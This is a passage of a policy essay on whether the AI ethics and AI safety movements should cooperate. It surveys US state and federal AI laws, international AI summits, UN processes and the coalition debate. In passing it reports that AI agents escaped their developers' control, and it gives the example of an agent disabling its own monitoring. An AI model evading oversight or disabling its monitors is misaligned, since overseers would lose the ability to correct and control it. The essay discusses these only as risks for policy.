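The White House budget office (OMB) then wrote rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required minimum precautions for "safety-impacting" systems, such as software that controls a dam, and "rights-impacting" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a government benefit. A system could be both. Agencies using rights-impacting systems also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, the National Law Review noted. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to stop using any system that didn't comply,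 according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*.

The memo's "safety-impacting" label mostly covered ordinary physical danger rather than AI that escapes human control, so the memo did less to connect the two communities than its two labels suggest. But it showed that officials could use one procedure for both kinds of harm and add steps where discrimination was likely. The ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step", because national security agencies and state governments could still use AI in discriminatory ways.

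CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its requirement that developers report their safety tests. In April, the budget office replaced the memo and merged its two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test these systems and keep people in charge of them, but the new memo left out the specific steps against discrimination. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both sides lost rules in 2025, but the safety side kept an agency that tests advanced models.

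### SB 1047 and the problem of a narrow bill

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk alone. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

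The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored the bill together with Encode and the California branch of Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with investors, some academic researchers and several California Democrats in Congress. One of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, made an argument familiar from AI ethics, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

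Wiener weakened the bill to win votes. Amendments that August removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. They also limited the attorney general's power to penalize a company before its model had caused harm. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September.

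The narrow scope of SB 1047 was probably not the main reason Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone was using them for important decisions or with sensitive data, which sounds like a request for the kind of law ethics advocates wanted. But legislators had been working on a separate bill against algorithmic discrimination, AB 2930, which died that summer after amendments had narrowed it to employment. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the most advanced models.

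### What changed in SB 53, New York and Illinois

The bigger difference was that SB 53 demanded less. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for failing to prevent a disaster. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

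Encode and Economic Security Project Action's California branch returned as sponsors. The plan for CalCompute also survived, though it depended on future funding. CalCompute had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it gave a partner with economic concerns a reason to come back after the veto. Neither bill gave civil-rights groups anything comparable.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, legislators passed a version that barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of mass death or enormous damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.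 The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had given up. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't begin until 2028.

None of these three laws has a general rule against discrimination. Safety advocates therefore got them passed without bargaining over hiring or housing, but the laws give civil-rights groups little of their own to defend.

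### Colorado's law against discrimination

Colorado did the reverse. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed with stated reservations in May 2024, covered discrimination but not catastrophic risk. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies using such systems would have had to assess their effects, tell people the systems were being used and offer a way to appeal.

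Businesses objected to the cost, and Polis kept asking for changes. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the original law took effect, they replaced it with a weaker one that kept the notices but dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination. Someone turned down for an apartment may learn that software was involved, but the landlord doesn't have to check in advance whether the software treats Black applicants worse.

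### Which parts get traded away?

| Measure | Weakened or removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules delayed, machinery exempted | Bans on certain uses, systemic-risk rules |
| Biden's order and memo | Safety-test reporting, specific steps against discrimination | Testing of high-impact government systems, federal testing institute |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Liability, shutdown requirement, audits | Published safety plans, whistleblower protection |
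| RAISE Act | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, 90% of the maximum first fine | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports |
| Colorado AI Act | Duty to prevent discrimination | Notices to people affected |

In the state laws, legislators mostly dropped rules that could stop a product or make a company pay for harm, and kept rules that require companies to disclose information. Safety advocates lost the ban on dangerous releases in New York, and civil-rights advocates lost the duty of care in Colorado.

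Suppose a state senate has 40 members and a bill needs 21 votes. Twelve senators want audits of frontier models, and ten others want companies to test hiring software for bias. Neither group can pass its own part alone, but a bill with both parts gets 22 votes if they all support it. Combining the parts adds another problem, though, because legislators can cut one group's section to save the other's.

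Employers then persuade ten of the remaining senators to support the audits if the bias tests are removed from the bill. The audits would still pass with 22 votes, and the twelve senators who care most about them no longer need their partners' votes. Frontier developers could offer the ten the opposite deal, but the employers' deal is more likely to succeed. Bias tests would cost thousands of local businesses money, and every senator has some of them in their district. The audits would affect perhaps a dozen companies, most of them based elsewhere.

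The difference in cost helps explain why Europe postponed the high-risk rules and left the systemic-risk rules unchanged, though the missing standards mattered too. A president hostile to diversity programs also had reasons besides cost for dropping the steps against discrimination.

Separate bills would avoid this trade, but California's 2024 bills on catastrophe and discrimination both failed. Partners who choose a combined bill could make the trade harder by linking its parts. For instance, the bill could start the audits and the bias tests on the same day and let regulators postpone them only together. EU legislators gave the parts of the AI Act separate starting dates, so they could later delay the high-risk rules without touching the rest. With a shared date, safety groups would have had more reason to fight the delay, but they would also have risked waiting until December 2027 for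 the systemic-risk rules.

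## Have global summits and the UN joined the two agendas?

Governments can easily put discrimination and loss of control into one summit declaration because declarations aren't binding. Since 2023 they have held four large AI summits and started a separate process at the United Nations. They widened the agenda from the dangers of frontier models to jobs, languages and the environment, and in November 2026 some of them narrowed it again. Advocates from both sides can find their concerns in the resulting texts, but few of the promises would help both.

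### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, to plan what the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called "the safe development of frontier AI". James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed fairness, privacy and reducing bias among the issues to address, but said much less about them.

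Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and experts wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. Two digital-rights groups and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, organized the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signers called the summit a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules, according to UNI Global Union, which quoted the letter. Signers included Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

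The complaint about the guest list was only partly fair. The organizers had invited AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, so both research communities were represented. Workers' organizations fared worse. Kate Bell of the TUC said in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that unions had been "denied proper representation", although AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired.

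### Seoul

At the second summit, in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals. Ministers from a larger group of countries named the risks that a model might evade human oversight or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China took part but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

The most demanding promise came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks and to say what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

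The commitment to stop was voluntary and each company chose its own limits, but it gave outsiders something to check. It covered only severe risks. Although the leaders' declaration included inclusivity, no company made a similar promise about discrimination, such as holding back a model that recommended lower salaries for women. Only companies signed the commitment, so neither ethics groups nor safety groups had a formal part in deciding whether a company had kept it.

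### Two readings of Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India in February 2025. The final statement covered access to AI in poorer countries, the future of work, market concentration and energy use. Fifty-eight countries signed at first, and the signatories included China and the African Union Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

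On one reading, the Paris summit was the first to take the wider effects of AI seriously. Governments worried about call-center jobs, or about models that barely work in their main language, could find little at Bletchley that addressed their concerns. In Paris they could help set the agenda, which overlapped with subjects AI ethics groups had studied for years.

On the other reading, safety advocates lost a process that had begun to produce commitments. In Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signers praised Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but only noted the earlier voluntary commitments. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* found nothing concrete about AI risks in the statement and quoted Max Tegmark's complaint that it "completely ignores" what countries had agreed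 at Bletchley.

Britain's reasons for refusing to sign were close to this second reading. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Vice President JD Vance told the summit too much regulation could hold the industry back. Both governments refused to sign, but they don't seem to have wanted the same changes.

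RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British security think tank, gives reason to doubt the assumption in both readings that the ethics side gained what the safety side lost. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and companies' safety plans had to be presented in hotels around the city. But discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a €200 billion fund. The new agenda may have mainly benefited investment and sidelined both communities. Ethics advocates got more of their vocabulary into the summit's statement, but it did not require any company to test for bias.

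### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. They emphasized access to computing power, skills, science and economic growth alongside secure and trustworthy AI. Amba Kak of AI Now took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda suited the industry. That suspicion is reasonable, since the United States had rejected the Paris text a year earlier but accepted this one, which set out voluntary initiatives rather than binding duties.

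AI companies made two smaller, more specific promises. They would share anonymized data on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in employment, and they would improve tests of their models in more languages and local settings. Better language tests could help safety researchers find weak safeguards and ethics researchers find unequal treatment, but the companies didn't promise to withhold models that did badly on the tests.

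Civil-society groups took part mostly through the hundreds of panels and side events. Some also used the summit to prepare for the UN. The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights alliance that includes technology companies, reports in *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that it belongs to a network that made submissions to the UN during and after the summit.

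### One report for bias and loss of control

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They divided risks by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** someone uses AI to hurt people, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons.
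- **Malfunctions:** the system does harm that nobody intended. This category included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** harm comes from many people and companies adopting AI. Examples were job losses, damage to the environment, threats to privacy and dependence on a few suppliers.

A model that undervalues women's job applications and an agent that disables its own monitoring both count as malfunctions, so readers don't have to decide whether each is a "near-term" or "long-term" problem. This avoids the trouble with those terms that Prunkl and Whittlestone described.

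The categories fit some ethics concerns badly, though. Suppose software accurately predicts where police will make arrests, and the police send more officers to a neighborhood where they already stop too many people. Residents may object to the software doing what its buyers wanted, which is not a malfunction.

The second edition, in February 2026, was narrower and concentrated on new risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. It still covered loss of control and effects on jobs, and it added a section on human autonomy, which covers people relying too much on AI or becoming attached to it. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer had their own sections. A critic from the ethics side can therefore argue that the report gives fairness less room than it did a year earlier, even as governments at the summits were talking more about inclusion.

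The omissions have a reasonable defense. Researchers have studied bias for many years, while officials have few other places to find a careful summary of the evidence on loss of control. A shorter report may also be more useful to them. But this defense depends on someone else covering what the report left out, and the obvious candidate is the UN's new scientific panel.

### How the UN chose its experts

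UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its members included Abeba Birhane, who studies racism and other abuse in training data; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Alondra Nelson. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small UN office for AI, but not an international regulator.

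Nelson and Bengio also co-sponsored a declaration around that time. According to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*, they asked researchers to include diverse perspectives and assess risks openly, and the signers included officials from the Center for AI Safety, IBM and Alibaba. The declaration committed nobody to a particular measure, but it brought together Nelson, who wrote a well-known sociotechnical critique, and Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of extinction.

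Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, and the General Assembly then set up the dialogue in resolution 79/325, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains. More than 2,600 candidates responded to the UN's open call for the panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, considering region, gender and discipline, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members, who include Bengio and Maria Ressa, serve as individuals rather than for their governments.

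This selection process gives more countries a say than the summits did, because a summit's host government can invite whomever it likes. It doesn't guarantee a balance between ethics and safety, since neither is a category in the selection rules.

### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its first report, written in three months, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News preview carried by Global Issues, described the meeting's question as whether AI could benefit everyone "safely, fairly and without causing 'catastrophic harm'". More than 3,000 people came, from 163 countries and over 1,000 outside organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken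 part in a discussion on AI.

Outside groups took part in the main programme as well as side events. The UN had invited them to apply to co-chair sessions on themes such as access to AI and its social effects, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the track on safe and trustworthy AI with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Chima gave a keynote in the high-level segment for the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital-rights network (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss group interested in catastrophic risk, held a side event with Tsinghua University, according to 王 and 陈 (2026) in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.

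The dialogue resulted in a summary by the two diplomats who chaired it. Recurring themes included human rights, children, and the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Governments hadn't negotiated the text, so it could easily cover both agendas without anyone making concessions. For the same reason, it is hard to tell which parts a government would defend.

Two months later, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026) proposed that the UN draw up a common safety baseline grounded in human-rights law. It would draw on existing documents, including the commitments companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. They also complained that the scientists and diplomats had no structured way to talk to each other, and asked for a trust fund so that poorer governments and civil-society groups could attend.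 Their proposal would join the two agendas in one standard, but someone would still have to decide what happens when a model passes the tests for dangerous capabilities and fails the ones for discrimination.

### The Paris Call returns to catastrophic risk

By autumn, AI agents had escaped their developers' control and several AI executives were calling for a slower pace. On November 9, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments and ten companies signed at once, along with SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, the foreign-policy institute Ifri and Bengio's safety organization, LawZero. No AI ethics or civil-rights group was among them.

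Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined the list by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 national leaders on it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined the discussions.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Government of the Netherlands, commits signers to a shared way of evaluating frontier models. It concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting their models down, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration doesn't mention bias, workers or human rights, which makes it one of the narrowest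 texts of the series, even though France, the host, had widened the agenda in 2025.

Even so, the Call's duties are weak. Developers must support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the 2025 appeal for red lines, said the Call lacked teeth.

### Bridgetown and the off switch

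Guterres brought the agendas back together on November 23 at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. More than 250 people attended, from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). He wants a global framework within a year that would include common testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, plus help for every country to put these into practice (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

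In Bridgetown, help for poorer countries was part of the safety argument. The UN's scientific panel had just reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. If only a few rich countries can test a model, those failures may go unnoticed until the public encounters them.

The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, went further. Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and wanted it to be a condition of sale. The Paris Call's signers had also promised shutdown mechanisms, but developers control those. A switch controlled by the buyer would serve both ethics and safety advocates, because a government could use it against an agent that was attacking a bank, or against a benefits system that was wrongly cutting off disabled people, without waiting for the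 developer to agree that there was a problem. The switch would not stop copies running elsewhere, and a country that depended on the model might be afraid to use it.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies must be accountable too, and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

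### Britain's Manchester Compact

A week after Bridgetown, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and be kept from "bad actors".

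Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

An ethics group could use the second and third aims, because disclosure and outside checks can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Whether they reveal both will depend on the details, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards first. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Unless others help write the standards, "risk" will probably mean much the same as it did in the Paris Call.

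A G20 agreement would reach further than Macron's because the G20 includes the United States and China, but it would also be harder to get. Burnham has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting.

### Did a longer agenda weaken the duties?

Comparing the Seoul and Paris summits suggests that commitments weakened as the agenda broadened. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to hold back a model if its risks were intolerable. In Paris nine months later, governments covered many more subjects but asked much less of companies. Delegates could claim progress on inclusion, although nobody had agreed to do anything for workers whom biased software had rejected.

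But narrow texts haven't reliably been stronger. The Bletchley Declaration put no duties on companies, and the Paris Call leaves its signers much room to decide what is appropriate. The United States stayed out of both the broad Paris statement and the narrow Paris Call, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose scope fell between the two and which required very little. Governments that want everyone's signature but can't compel it will tend to get weak duties, whatever the subject.

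The wider agenda did change who was present, which affects what the two communities could ask for next. Small countries have reasons to want protection from both unfair and uncontrolled systems, and they can't avoid either by building their own frontier models. Before the next UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027, their governments could press for the same tests to cover both risks. Incident reporting would be a good place to start. The Paris Call's signers want to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of other serious harm. If the definition of an incident also named wrongful denials of benefits or medical care, a health ministry in Sierra Leone could warn one in Barbados about a discriminatory model through the same channel it would use for a rogue agent.

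## Should the two sides form a single coalition?

Some advocates want ethics and safety groups to form one standing coalition that chooses its demands together and takes on the AI companies as a single movement. This would go further than reporting incidents through the same channel. Opponents on both sides fear losing control of their cause, ethics advocates to a richer partner and safety advocates to a broader political agenda.

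### The case for union

Supporters of a single coalition focus on who causes the harm. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and everyone else bears the risk. On this view, campaigners don't have to settle whether today's models are crude text generators or early steps towards superintelligence before working together. Even a crude system can wrongly cut off someone's benefits, or cause a catastrophe if a government connects it to nuclear weapons.

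Many of the remedies overlap too. Liability, competition law, copyright suits and limits on computing power would all restrain the same companies, whichever side proposed them. Each side could also learn from the other. Safety advocates pay more attention to research done before a product exists, while ethics advocates have more practice at challenging corporate power and companies' claims about their products.

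A single coalition might also have more political influence. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, points out that the quarrel helps people who want almost no regulation. One of their groups, the super PAC Leading the Future, set out to raise $125 million to spend on elections. Safety groups seem to have a particular need for partners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But unions and parents' groups can deliver the messages about jobs and children as well as an AI ethics institute can.

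Two sides with a common opponent may also disagree about how far to restrict AI. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may want strict rules for AI and still welcome its use in medicine, even if it does some harm. Someone who expects uncontrollable superintelligence may want the research to stop. The two sides may not always share an opponent either, because the company that builds a model often isn't the one that does the harm. A tenant turned down by screening software has a complaint against the landlord and the software vendor, and a safety group has little reason to pursue either.

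### Why many ethics advocates object

Timnit Gebru made the best-known case against the safety movement in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She wrote that effective altruism was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. If so, ethics advocates who formed a coalition with the safety movement would be allying with people who helped cause the problem.

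AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems in Europe, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists rank them. Its September 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argues that dialogue can't work while "one framework is designed to override the other." The overriding framework they mean is expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability.

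If a quadrillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average. A program that stops a faulty system from cutting off 100,000 people's benefits looks small next to that, even though nobody can measure such a tiny change in the chance of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp add that this calculation doesn't work for rights, because a gain for one person can't simply cancel a violation of another's rights.

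A safety advocate can reply without mentioning future generations. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected death toll is about 80 million. Ethics advocates may think 1% is far too high, but that is a disagreement about evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist.

Müller and Spielkamp themselves suggest possible common ground. They describe how human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. A safety advocate who found this plausible would have their own reason to defend rights.

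In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideals behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

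In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. An idea's history also can't show whether a model will escape its developers' control, but it can matter to someone deciding whom to trust. A disabled activist, for example, may reasonably want to know what a prospective ally thinks of "improving" humanity.

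**Co-optation.** Leclerc reports that some ethics researchers, including Gebru, think companies have already captured the safety agenda. A developer can pass a test for dangerous capabilities, advertise the result, and keep harming people in ways the test doesn't cover. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) warned in a talk on charitable giving and big AI companies that "philanthropy can be mere reputation laundering", and that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong.

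Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the fear of extinction didn't come from corporate marketing. Several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

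This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it can still be convenient for the companies. Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk suits them because it doesn't threaten their current business. That argument fits the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction better than the November 2026 lawsuit, whose plaintiffs want to stop the companies from releasing better models.

### How donors keep the sides apart

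Ethics advocates worry about unequal funding because a coalition's main donor can shape its demands. Leclerc estimates that outside donors gave $110–130 million to AI safety research in 2024, and that about 60% came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Safety researchers therefore depend heavily on one funder's judgment, and a coalition that relied on safety funding might too.

Leclerc's more original point is that donors on both sides reward the quarrel. Researchers may sincerely believe their criticisms of the other side, but those criticisms also appeal to their funders. An ethics researcher who says that talk of extinction takes money from work on present harms also tells a progressive foundation why its next grant matters. A safety researcher who calls ethics work too vague tells a technical funder what it wants to hear.

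Meanwhile, joint work can fail to fit either side's funding programs. Suppose a researcher wants to look inside a language model to find where it stores racial stereotypes. The method comes from AI safety and the question from AI ethics. Leclerc compared this kind of project with the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals and with the aims of Humanity AI, the foundations' joint initiative, and found that it fit neither. A list of rejected applications would be better evidence, since grant officers can fund projects outside their stated priorities. Still, setting aside a few million dollars for such projects would be a cheap way to find out how many people want to do them.

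### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim is the most testable of these objections. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line in its reply to the editorial.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. For that to be true, hype must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the growth must have reduced efforts against present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have produced both the investment and the fear. This alternative reveals a gap in the critics' case but doesn't prove them wrong.

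Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

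Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five headlines with short introductions or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

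The table gives the average effect of reading about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
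| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. A negative figure for immediate harm would suggest that they had also distracted people from it, but only one figure is negative. In Study 2, participants who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger. People in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

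Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. That conclusion is fair, though the result from Study 2 is worth testing again. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments and takes the optimistic view stated in its title. That view may be right about the public, but ethics advocates are mainly worried about institutions. A person can fear both dangers equally, but a foundation has to divide its money between them, and a committee has to divide its hearing time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

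Institutions' actions so far give mixed evidence on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from concerns such as discrimination. Britain's AI Security Institute said it would not focus on bias, and the drafters of Europe's code of practice at first made discrimination an optional concern. But ten foundations promised $500 million for work on AI and society after two years of headlines about extinction. Nobody knows what any of these institutions would have done without those headlines. Researchers could learn more by counting hearings and grants on AI discrimination before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and comparing the trend with that for another civil-rights issue that didn't have to compete with extinction risk for attention.

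### Why some safety advocates object

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against safety advocates taking public positions on housing, immigration or the Middle East, while accepting that they need politics to get regulation, liability and treaties. It gives the analogy of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was.

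The essay cites climate activism as a warning. Activists campaigned to save the planet for everyone's children, but industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting this as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking up other progressive issues. The essay therefore recommends that safety organizations be formally nonpartisan and look for champions in both parties, and that their best-known people keep their opinions on other issues to themselves.

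Discrimination by AI is much closer to AI safety than zoning is, but a Republican legislator may still see it as part of a package. In the comments, the essay's author adds that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, so an alliance would tie safety advocates to people who reject their main premise. A commenter replies that avoiding the left has already done damage, because safety-minded people had no one to make them wary of commercial motives, so they went to work for AI companies and helped them race.

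Safety advocates also worry that a long list of demands will lose them votes. In *The Flood*, Leicht imagines a politician who cares deeply about making frontier models safe but disagrees with most advocates about privacy, copyright or general technology regulation. If advocates punish every such disagreement, the politician may stop proposing compromises. An ethics advocate would object to some of those compromises, such as the deal Congress considered that offered federal audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws.

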